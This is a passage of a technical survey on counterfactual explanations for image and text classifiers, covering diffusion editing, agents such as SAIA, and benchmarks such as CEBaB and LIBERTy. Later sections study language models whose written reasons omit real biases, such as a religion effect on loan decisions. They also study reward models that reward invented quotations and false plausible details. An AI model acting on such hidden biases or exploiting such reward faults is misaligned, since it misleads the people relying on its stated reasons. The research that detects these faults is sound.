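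The formula requires a classifier that works on noisy pictures, but most classifiers were trained only on clean ones. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced DiME, which estimates a clean picture at every step and computes the classifier's gradient on that picture. This requires about 1,800 denoising steps for each counterfactual image. A later version, FastDiME, needs fewer gradient calculations.

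Following the gradient can also produce an adversarial example, an image with a tiny change that flips the classifier's label but means nothing to a person. Such an image meets the usual mathematical definition of a counterfactual because it is close to the original and gets a different label. Denoising removes some but not all of these changes.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use a second classifier that has been made robust to adversarial changes. Their method, DVCE, works with any classifier of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but its edits reflect the second classifier as well as the one the user wants to explain.

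Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, avoid the second classifier. They use visual explanation methods to choose the region to edit, and prune the classifier's gradient. The quality of the edit then depends on choosing the right region, but heat maps can highlight a watermark whether or not the classifier relies on it.

### Better criteria for counterfactual images

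Earlier work mostly judged counterfactual images by how realistic they were and how little they differed from the original. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that an explanation can do well on both counts and still fail to show how the classifier works. If a face is nearly neutral, a faint change to unrelated pixels may be enough to remove the label "smiling", but a clear change to the mouth would be more informative. They adapt three criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explaining expert systems:

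- Fidelity: the edit should reflect the classifier's general behaviour. One measure is the share of label changes that also occur in a second network, trained to imitate the first from different starting weights.
- Understandability: the edit should change few attributes. The measure is 1 minus the average change in the other attributes divided by the largest change. If three attributes change by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875.
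- Sufficiency: different edits of one image should reveal different influences. The measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two edits.

They also test whether the images help repair a classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers looks for edits that changed the classifier's label without changing the property it should detect. They add these images to the training set with their original labels and retrain the classifier. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that disappear, so raising accuracy from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%.

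The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) trains a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients. It follows the copy's gradients to edit an image and checks the original classifier's output after each step. It also restores the original pixels outside the edited area and prevents a second edit from repeating the first.

The table compares SCE with DiME and FastDiME on classifiers that had learned shortcuts. The first dataset adds a copyright tag that tends to appear with smiles. In the second, the classifier should judge the brightness of a small square but relies on the background. In the third, all the tumour samples come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another.

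| Dataset | Method | Labels changed | Changes that also occurred in the second network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles with a tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Squares | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | −3.3% |
| | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Tumours | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
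| | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

DiME changed most of the labels in two of the datasets, but its images hardly helped repair the classifiers. The share of labels changed is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality. SCE's success comes largely from the smoother copy, without which it changed only 2% of the labels for the squares.

For a classifier of blond hair, SCE could change the label by altering either the hair colour or features associated with being male or female. The second edit reveals a shortcut that a user who saw only the first would miss.

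### Switching concepts while the image forms

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents C-VCE, a method that lets the user choose what to change, whereas SCE selects the change automatically. C-VCE places a concept bottleneck inside the diffusion network. At each denoising step, the network estimates concepts such as "smiling" or "young" from the noisy picture, and the user can override these values. The rest of the network then predicts the noise from the new values.

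To strengthen the edit, C-VCE compares two predictions, one with the user's values c′ and one with the network's own estimates c:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, c′) − w · ε(xₜ, c).

Oueslati and colleagues chose w = 3, which exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. A mask restricts the edit to areas where a classifier's gradient is large, and the rest of the picture is pulled back towards the original. C-VCE therefore needs gradients as well as concept labels for training, and users must train its diffusion network for their type of image.

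On photographs from CelebA, the researchers switched on "smiling" and checked whether a separate classifier detected a smile. They compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed images:

| Measure | C-VCE | L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Smile detected | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Average pixel change | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Face detector failed on the edited image | 2.4% | 3.8% |

C-VCE changed the pictures less and damaged fewer faces, but this test mainly shows that it can add a smile. To explain another decision, such as whether a person looks attractive, one would have to add a smile and see how the output of the classifier making that decision changes.

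The researchers also tried to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. L-DVCE produced a detectable beard in 74.8% of cases, often with visible flaws, and C-VCE in only 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues see C-VCE's low rate as a strength, because the method preserves the correlations in the data.

A generator that cannot produce an image of a woman with a beard is poorly suited to measuring causal effects, because it cannot be used to test how a classifier would respond to one. The flawed images from L-DVCE don't reliably show this either, since the classifier may be responding to the flaws.

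### Directions that work for every image

Steering a diffusion model with gradients requires a new search for every photograph. A diffusion autoencoder allows a faster approach because it gives each image a short code. One can fit a linear function of the code that imitates the classifier, then edit any image by moving its code in the direction in which this function changes fastest. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), several fast methods, including *Global Counterfactual Directions* and *LeapFactual*, also find one direction per classifier.

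A single direction combines all the attributes the classifier uses. Suppose the imitation of a classifier for blond hair gives the score 2 × hair lightness + 1 × makeup, and a positive score means "blond". A photograph with a value of 1 for both attributes scores 3. The shortest path to a score of zero ends at −0.2 for hair lightness and 0.4 for makeup. This edit changes both attributes, so it doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

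Bender, Kunz and colleagues' disentangled diffusion autoencoder, or DiDAE, changes one property at a time. Its codes come from a foundation model, a general-purpose network such as CLIP, which stays fixed. A dictionary supplies directions vₖ in the space of codes, and cₖ is the amount of direction k in an image. An edit changes this amount to c′ₖ:

z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ) · vₖ.

The new amount is the lowest or highest value found in a set of real images, whichever moves the score towards the other class. If both values in the example range from −1.5 to 1.5, darkening the hair gives a score of −2 and changes the label, while removing the makeup gives 0.5 and doesn't. In an earlier version of the method, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) reversed the sign of cₖ instead. Fixed rules like this change some images too little and push others beyond anything in the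 data.

A diffusion decoder turns the edited code into an image. It also receives a detailed noise code for the original image, which preserves the pose, layout and texture. The dictionary can come from labelled attributes, from the directions in which the codes vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder.

The table shows results for a blond-hair classifier that had learned to rely on gender. "Confirmed changes" is the share of images whose label change carried over to a second network.

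| Method | Confirmed changes | Gain | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per classifier | 53.6% | 5.0% | 15.6 |
| DiME | 19.5% | 16.0% | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | 8.4% | 13.1% | 1.5 |
| SCE | 96.5% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 35.5% | 14.3 |

SCE changed far more labels, but DiDAE's images were more useful for repairing the classifier. Bender, Kunz and colleagues trust the gain from repair more than the number of changed labels, because some of SCE's edits added masks and textures to faces and happened to fool both networks. They ran SCE once and DiDAE four times, so the comparison is uneven. On the squares, SCE had the higher gain, 90.6% against 77.0%. DiDAE was about 2,400 times as fast there, but only 17 times as fast on the tumour images. These speeds exclude the time to train the decoder.

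DiDAE can also search a large dictionary for the directions a classifier uses. It fits a linear model that imitates the classifier using only a few directions, edits images along each of them, and runs the real classifier on the edited images. A label change counts only if encoding the edited image shows that the intended property moved the right way.

To test this search, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using photographs selected so that it would rely on water jets. According to the linear imitation, the water-jet direction changed the label 444 times, and 92 of these changes passed both checks. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" would have ranked second without the checks, but only 4 of its 309 changes passed both.

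The search also found an unplanted shortcut in a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to distinguish freight from passenger railway cars. Editing images along a direction for rail tracks produced 40 confirmed label changes. Retraining with the edited images raised the average accuracy across groups with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. The evidence for this improvement is weak, because the original classifier mislabelled only 2 of the 45 test photographs with tracks.

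DiDAE needs only the classifier's outputs to produce and check its edits, but repairing the classifier requires retraining it. Users can download a decoder and a dictionary for everyday photographs, but may have to train both for other types of image. If the linear imitation of the classifier does not capture a property that the classifier uses, the search never tests that property.

The edits are also less precise on varied photographs than on faces. Edits to rail tracks often rearranged the whole scene, and some left no railway car in the picture. The check on the new picture confirms that the "tracks" value changed, but something else in the scene could have changed the label.

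## Stating concepts in words and testing them

DiDAE can only test properties already in its dictionary. Language models can propose new ones as sentences, including combinations such as "a red object made of metal". But a clear sentence can be convincing even if it is wrong, so recent systems pair the language model with experiments on the classifier.

### From edited images to a rule

Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, look for rules that describe a classifier's behaviour on all images, not just one. Their method has four stages:

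1. Take a sample of images and edit each one until the classifier's label flips. The editing methods need the classifier's gradients.
2. Have a captioning model describe how each edited image differs from its original.
3. Give a language model all the descriptions, along with the direction of each label change, and ask it for rules that could explain them.
4. Test the proposed rules, first by correlation and then by editing images.

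Each edited image from the first stage changes the label, but the reason is often ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown and the label flips, the classifier may respond to red objects, to red metal objects or to brown ones. Comparing many pairs of original and edited images narrows the possibilities. The language model receives only "0" and "1" as class names, so it can't infer a rule from them.

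The fourth stage is necessary because the captions sometimes describe changes that did not happen, and the language model can add errors of its own. It starts with a cheap filter. A model that answers questions about pictures checks which images contain the concept c, and the filter compares the answers with the classifier's labels y:

DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c).

I is the mutual information, and H is the entropy of the concept, which measures how uncertain it is that the concept is present. Zablocki and colleagues call the ratio "directed information", but it measures only correlation.

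For the concepts that pass, an image-editing model adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from those that have it. The researchers then calculate the CaCE and the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a yes-or-no classifier, the PNS minus the CaCE is the share of images in which the concept moves the label away from the class it is supposed to favour. A small gap suggests that the concept consistently moves the label in one direction.

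### The red metal object

The first test used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects of various colours, materials and shapes. The researchers trained 12 classifiers, using two types of network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, for each of six rules. All were at least 96% accurate. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of the 12.

One rule was "contains a red metal object". For the vision transformer, the language model proposed six concepts:

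| Proposed concept | CaCE | PNS | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red metal object | 70.7% | 70.7% | 63.2% |
| Red object | 43.4% | 43.9% | 40.1% |
| Metal object | 12.6% | 14.1% | 0.3% |
| Cube | 11.1% | 13.6% | 0.2% |
| Sphere | 9.6% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Rubber object | 8.6% | 10.6% | 1.3% |

"Red object" has a partial effect because removing every red object also removes the red metal ones, but adding a red rubber object should change nothing.

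The only failure was with the ResNet trained on the same rule. The language model proposed "red object" (CaCE 42.9%) and "metal object" (CaCE 11.6%) but never combined them. When the researchers tried the combination by hand, its CaCE was 61.6%.

A user could make this repair only if both halves of the rule passed the filter. "Metal object" had a correlation score of 3.6%, and in later experiments the researchers edited images only for concepts that scored at least 15%. That threshold would have excluded the second half of the rule before anyone tested it.

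The results also show how inaccurate the edits were. An accurate classifier of red metal objects should change its label almost every time the editor adds such an object or removes them all, so the true rule should have a CaCE close to 100%. For the 11 successes, its CaCE ranged from 24.2% to 71.7%. The lowest values were for "metal object" and "rubber object", probably because many objects in a scene fit these descriptions and the editor has to remove all of them.

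Other estimates were too high. Rubber objects should not matter to a classifier of red metal objects, yet their CaCE was 8.6%. The ranking of the rules was right despite these errors, but the percentages are poor estimates of how strongly each classifier relied on a concept.

The captioning model could not describe changes in shape or size, so Zablocki and colleagues chose only rules about colour and material for the test.

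### Faces and driving scenes

In the second test, the researchers explained a classifier that labels people in CelebA photographs as old or young. The language model proposed 27 concepts, and six passed the correlation filter. The researchers then combined some of them by hand.

| Concept | CaCE | PNS | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 2.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.0% | 3.5% | 28.1% |
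| Forehead wrinkles | 6.5% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 6.5% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Glasses | 11.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Drooping eyelids | 2.5% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 24.6% | 25.4% | 61.4% |
| Glasses and both forehead and eye wrinkles | 26.8% | 28.9% | 65.6% |

Of the six single concepts, a receding hairline had the highest correlation but the smallest effect, while glasses had the largest effect despite barely passing the filter. Together, the two changed more labels than the sum of their separate effects, so the classifier seems to combine several signs of age.

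Correlation predicts the effect poorly, so the filter may discard concepts that matter. Grey hair scored 12.3%, so it was never tested with edits. But grey hair mattered far more than glasses for the age classifier that Bjøru and colleagues studied on the same collection.

In the third test, a classifier used photographs taken from a car to predict whether the car could turn right. Other researchers had deliberately trained it to predict "cannot" when there were vehicles on the left. The strongest explanations were dense traffic (CaCE of 51%), dense traffic in the left lane (45%), and dense traffic close to the car (27%).

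The list includes the planted fault but doesn't isolate it. Adding dense traffic to a street often fills the left lane too, which could explain the first result. Adding vehicles everywhere except the left lane would distinguish between the two explanations.

Tests on this classifier also showed how much the first two stages contribute. A language model asked to guess biases from the class names alone did not suggest the left lane. GIFT also missed the fault when given a separate caption for each image instead of a description of the differences. On CLEVR, the same change reduced the number of correct rules from 11 to 4.

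In an earlier user study, people who saw only images and their labels failed to notice the fault, while 65% of those who saw counterfactual images found it. GIFT's success is a single case, so it can't be compared directly with that percentage, but it suggests that evidence from the classifier helps both people and language models think of the right hypothesis.

*Visual Persuasion* (2026) uses a similar method for models that choose between options based on images. A vision-language model describes the edits that influenced the decisions. The system groups these descriptions, summarises each group, and condenses the summaries into broader themes. It then applies the themes to images as new edits to test their influence.

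### An agent that chooses its experiments

GIFT follows a fixed sequence, and the user has to decide what to try next. An agent is a language model that runs an experiment, reads the results and plans the next one itself. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced one such agent, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA). It writes short programs that generate or edit images and run a vision model on them. It revises its hypotheses as it works but does not test its final conclusion.

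Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, add this test. Their agent, SAIA, needs only the classifier's scores and a collection of images. Given a target such as "vase", it works as follows:

1. It looks up the real photographs with the highest scores, proposes attributes that might explain them, and generates or edits images to test each one. It continues until it reaches a conclusion.
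2. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for images that should score low. All twenty include the target object, but only the first ten include the attribute.
3. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
4. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it examines the exceptions and returns to step 1.

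For instance, SAIA first concluded that a classifier favoured teddy bears in educational settings. The test results did not fit this well, because the highest-scoring images showed a child interacting with the bear. SAIA used this observation to form its next hypotheses.

The limit is ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four. A round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

### A benchmark with planted reliances

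To check SAIA's conclusions, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known faults. The faults cover 18 kinds of reliance on attributes such as the object's colour or material, the setting, and the age or gender of a person nearby. Each classifier combines two existing networks, one that detects the object, such as a bird, and one that checks for the attribute, such as a beach. If the bird is present without the beach, the classifier lowers its score.

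A number, α, sets the strength of the reliance, but the paper defines it inconsistently. The main text says the score is multiplied by α when the attribute is missing, yet it also says a higher α means a stronger reliance. If the score is 0.8 and α is 0.9, multiplying by α lowers the score only to 0.72, so the reliance is weak. Multiplying by 1 − α lowers it to 0.08, so the reliance is strong.

The appendix reports that accuracy hardly changes when α is at most 0.3 and collapses when it exceeds 0.5, which fits multiplying the score by 1 − α. But it also lists α = 1.0 as "no discount", which fits multiplying by α. The accuracy results make sense only if a higher α means a larger reduction, so α = 0.9 most likely removes 90% of the score and α = 0.5 half.

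The main measure is predictiveness. For each explanation, the researchers generate ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, then calculate the share for which the explanation predicts the right outcome. SAIA's average predictiveness rose steadily over the rounds for both strengths of reliance and approached that of the correct description. SAIA's predictiveness was lower for α = 0.5, where the reliance is harder to detect.

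SAIA also did better than a single run of a MAIA-style agent, the best of ten such runs, and a baseline that described the top-scoring images without any experiments.

Some of the rise is expected, because SAIA keeps working until its conclusion passes a very similar test. But the best-of-ten alternative also selected its answer by predictiveness and still did worse, so selection alone doesn't explain SAIA's advantage.

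A second comparison suggests that the advantage is modest. The researchers asked GPT-4 which of two explanations, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, was closer in meaning to the correct description. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's between 59% and 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

### When two attributes matter

Li and colleagues built ten more classifiers that each rely on two attributes. Five give a full score only if both attributes are present, for example when a bench is wooden and on a beach. The other five need only one.

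| Rule | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Both required | MAIA | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Either sufficient | SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Either sufficient | MAIA | 0% | 40% | 60% |

With five classifiers per rule, 80% is four successes and 20% is one. The difference between the rules is still plausible, because when both attributes are required, removing either lowers the score, so an incomplete conclusion tends to fail the final test. For example, if the conclusion is "wooden benches", a wooden bench in a park should score high, but the classifier gives it a low score.

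If either the wood or the beach is enough to produce the classifier's decision, changing a beach bench from wood to metal won't change that decision. The same thing happened with the ship image, which showed both a hull and open water. In such cases, experiments that change one attribute at a time can miss both.

Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops too early, once it has found one attribute. That could explain why it found only one attribute for one classifier, but not why it found neither for three others. SAIA concluded that the bench classifier preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA may have picked up something that accompanies the real attribute.

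### Findings in CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA also examined two widely used vision models without planted faults. For CLIP, the score measured how well an image matched a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist". The other model was a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for driving. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and that it detects cyclists better from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

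The researchers then checked these conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table gives the average scores.

| Target | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | Laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Cyclist (YOLOv8) | Rear or angled view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
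| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences have the expected sign on real photographs too, so they aren't limited to generated images. The difference shrank to 0.02 for teachers and doubled from 0.21 to 0.42 for pedestrians.

This check does not show that the attribute causes the difference. Pedestrians on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera, better lit or less hidden by parked cars. The cause matters for a self-driving car because a detector that misses distant people needs a different fix from one that misses people away from crosswalks.

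### Generated sets and edited pairs

The generated images have the same weakness. SAIA tests its conclusion by changing the wording of a prompt, and the image generator fills in the rest of the picture. The new wording does cause the difference in scores, but it can change more of the image than the named attribute.

Li and colleagues describe an example of how this can happen. Their image generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". Suppose a tie detector gives a score of 0.9 if a man wears the tie and 0.1 otherwise, and SAIA wants to know whether the detector relies on offices. With made-up figures, the generator might draw men in 90% of the office pictures but only 50% of the others. The average scores would be

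- office: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- elsewhere: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The gap of 0.32 would suggest that the detector relies heavily on offices, although it ignores them. If SAIA instead replaced only the background of each picture, the person and tie would stay the same, and the average difference would be zero.

Small sets add random error. In this example, two sets of ten pictures from the second prompt would typically differ by about 0.18 just because one happened to contain more men. Comparing two versions of the same picture removes this variation.

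An editing model can leave visible flaws in edited pairs or fail to make the change, as it often did on CLEVR. Freshly generated images also have the advantage of showing whether a conclusion holds across many different scenes. SAIA can edit images while it explores, but it bases its decision to stop on the generated sets. Also requiring a conclusion to pass a test on edited pairs would rule out many alternative explanations.

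### Which hypotheses the language model thinks of

Testing can confirm only concepts that the language model generates. SAIA's instructions list types of bias to look for, such as settings, demographics, lighting and camera angle, and include examples such as a preference for white dogs or for surfboards on beaches. These hints make common faults easier to find, but they may steer the search away from unusual ones.

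To test this, the benchmark includes some classifiers whose reliance follows a stereotype, such as preferring aprons worn by women, and others whose reliance reverses it. SAIA's explanations were less predictive for the reversed classifiers, though they still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's priors probably explain the difference.

The image generator could also be responsible, because it too has trouble with unusual combinations. To study its influence, the researchers tested SAIA on a tie detector that relies on men, replacing "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the reliance in every case, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, because there were few pictures without men for comparison.

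One way to reduce the language model's bias is to start from evidence, as GIFT does with edits that changed the classifier's label and SAIA does with the highest-scoring images. Another is to train the model that makes the proposals. In *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a vision-language model writes several descriptions of each unlabelled image. CLIP scores how well each description fits its own image compared with other images, and the vision-language model learns to prefer higher-scoring descriptions.

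After this training, a simple classifier that used the proposed concepts recognised plants and animals with 85.0% accuracy, up from 71.2% with concepts from the untrained model. In photographs of skin lesions, the method found coloured calibration patches that tend to appear next to benign lesions. When the researchers removed the training images the method flagged and retrained a classifier, the error rate that the patches caused on malignant lesions fell from 74.9% to 59.9%.

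Xiang and colleagues reward descriptions that distinguish images, whether or not a particular classifier uses the properties described. Their method could give an agent better candidate concepts, but the agent would still have to test whether the classifier uses them. The method may also inherit CLIP's limitations, since it doesn't reward descriptions of properties that CLIP can't recognise.

### Decisions about people

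Text is easier to edit than an image. For example, changing "Neil" to "Neila" in a résumé adds one letter and leaves the applicant's experience unchanged. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues use such edits to study language models that make yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. They look for concepts that influence the decision but are missing from the model's written reasons.

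Their system gives a language model 30 inputs for each task and prompts it to list attributes that might affect the classifier's decision. For each attribute, the system writes two versions of an input, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it, and compares the classifier's decisions on them. It repeats this for up to 2,500 inputs, dropping attributes that look unpromising as it goes.

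The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the decision differs. If an attribute has no influence, changes in its favour should be about as common as changes against it. Testing many attributes will produce some differences by chance, so the system requires stronger evidence for each attribute as the number of attributes grows. It also excludes any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the responses with changed decisions.

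Arcuschin and colleagues applied the system to seven language models from 2025. The table shows some of the effects, which are differences in acceptance rates and therefore estimates of the CaCE.

| Decision | Attribute | Language model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female instead of male | Gemma 3 27B | +5.0 points |
| Hiring | Better Spanish | QwQ-32B | +4.0 points |
| Loan | Better English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 points |
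| Loan | More formal application | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 points |
| Loan | Minority instead of majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.7 points |
| Admission | White-sounding name | Gemma 3 12B | −5.8 points |

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave the applicant's debts as the reason. It approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. A reader of either explanation alone would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part.

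To test the system, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour 20 attributes, sometimes openly and sometimes secretly. The system found 85% of the secret biases, always identified their direction accurately, and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones.

The edits were again a weak point. A language model checked whether each pair differed in anything besides the intended attribute, and 42% of the proposed attributes failed. This check may have passed some faulty edits and rejected some good ones. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can't find a bias that the language model doesn't propose. The proposals are based only on the applications, not the decisions, so they lack the kind of evidence that helped GIFT find the left lane.

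### Reward models and judges

Developers train language models with reward models, which score a response by predicting how much people would like it. A fault in the reward model can cause the language model to learn undesirable behavior. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) search for attributes of responses that raise the reward but that a capable language model, used as a judge, rates as undesirable.

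A language model proposes attributes based on responses and their rewards. The researchers don't tell it that they are looking for biases, because it might then repeat well-known ones. Other language models rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. The system keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations of them and repeats the process.

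This search found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model at the time, often prefers text with three spaces between words. The idea developed over four steps:

| Attribute | Change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

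The first proposal came from a single typing error in one response, and it lowered the reward model's score. A system that kept only attributes with a positive effect would have stopped developing it. The search also considers how poorly the judge rates an attribute, which is probably why it kept the early versions.

The final test covered 17 attributes, and 10 of them had a significant effect on both the reward model and the judge. The researchers used three language models from different companies to rewrite the responses, so an unintended change that only one model tends to make is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the attribute.

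A confirmed attribute can still be too narrow. The search found that, when users asked about invented events, the reward model favoured responses with a short quotation from a named official. The researchers then tested a broader attribute, false but plausible details of any kind. Such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred responses containing them only 16% of the time. The quotation was therefore one example of a more general fault.

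*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the explanations to repair a reward model. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six possible faults in the model, including a preference for polished or prestigious language. The researchers added these features to responses that people had rejected, without improving the content, and retrained the model to keep rejecting the edited responses.

Language models also act as judges that compare two responses. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) extracted concepts from numerical representations of the text to explain the choices of three such judges, using more than 27,000 pairs of responses. Sparse autoencoders gave much more interpretable concepts than the other methods tested and predicted the choices about as well. This approach doesn't rely on a language model to guess the concepts, but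 the concepts still need to be tested with edits.

Some text classifiers return only a label, without a score. *Label Forensics* (2025) describes a way to work out what such a label means by sending the classifier sentences. A language model writes many of these sentences, but it may rarely produce certain kinds of text, so the method also uses words from WordNet, a large dictionary organised by meaning, and a collection of harmful sentences.

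## Checking whether an explanation is right

SAIA's benchmark used planted faults to check whether an agent names the right attribute. Checking the size of an effect is harder because it requires the correct counterfactual for each input, which nobody has for ordinary photographs or texts. Two benchmarks for text classifiers provide a substitute. One uses real reviews that people edited by hand. The other uses texts generated by a causal model, so every cause is known.

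### Reviews edited by hand

*CEBaB* starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers changed one aspect of each review (the food, service, ambiance or noise) and tried to keep everything else the same. For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint, or delete it so that the review no longer mentions food. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled every aspect of each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

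The classifiers predict a rating from one to five stars. The table shows the CaCE of changing an aspect from negative to positive for one classifier based on the language model BERT. The last column shows how much the same edits changed the ratings people gave.

| Aspect | Classifier's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.90 stars | +1.84 stars |
| Service | +1.42 stars | +0.98 stars |
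| Ambiance | +1.27 stars | +0.93 stars |
| Noise | +0.75 stars | +0.72 stars |

A faithful explanation of this classifier would report 1.42 stars for service, even though service matters less to people.

The benchmark scores an explanation method by the distance between the effects it predicts and the measured ones. It uses three distances. Cosine distance measures error in direction, the difference in length measures error in size, and Euclidean distance is affected by both. For example, if the true effect on two class probabilities is (0.3, −0.3), a prediction of (0.6, −0.6) has the right direction, so its cosine distance is 0, but its length is wrong by 0.42. A prediction of (−0.3, 0.3) has the right length but the opposite direction, so its cosine distance is 2, the maximum.

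Most of the methods, including TCAV, did worse than a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and the same values for the other aspects, then takes the difference between the two outputs. Only two methods matched it on any of the distances. One erases a concept from the network's activations, and the other fits a regression to the aspect values.

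The comparison is not entirely fair, because the baseline uses the direction of the aspect's change and predicted values for all four aspects, while TCAV uses neither. The hand-made edits also aren't perfect counterfactuals. Some changed most of the review, and the labellers checked the four aspects but not properties such as length or tone.

### Texts generated from known causes

Toker and colleagues argue that hand edits only approximate the true counterfactuals, because nobody can rerun the process that produced a review. LIBERTy therefore specifies that process, with a causal graph and a rule for every concept in each of its three datasets.

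| Dataset | Type of text | Label to predict | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | Seven, including gender, race and department | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | One of three levels of quality | Eight, including education and age | 998 |

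In the first dataset, for instance, the nurse's department follows the rule

department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise).

Gender is 0 for female and 1 for male, race is 0 for African American, and the departments run from 0 to 3, with intensive care as 1 and psychiatry as 2. For an African American man with a noise value of 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. Changing his gender to female and keeping the same noise value lowers the sum to 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the counterfactual nurse works in intensive care. The measured effect of gender is therefore a total effect, which includes the effect of changing departments.

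GPT-4o then writes the text from the concept values, a persona (such as a few facts about the nurse's life), and a template taken from real texts or interview questions. The persona and template act as further noise terms. The counterfactual text uses the same persona and template, and GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, so there is no other randomness.

Thirteen people checked a sample of the texts and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in them. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility. For CV screening, they found only 84.7% of the values. A concept missing from the text can't affect the classifier, so some of the effects measured on that dataset may be smaller than the effect of stating the concept clearly.

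The researchers explained five language models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. The rules do not need to be true of real nurses or applicants, because the benchmark compares an explanation with the model's behaviour.

### How well the explanations matched

LIBERTy uses two measures. The error distance is the average of *CEBaB*'s three distances, so 0 is perfect. The second measure, order-faithfulness, takes two concept changes to the same text and checks whether the explanation ranks their effects correctly. For each class, it compares the sign of

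effect of change 1 − effect of change 2

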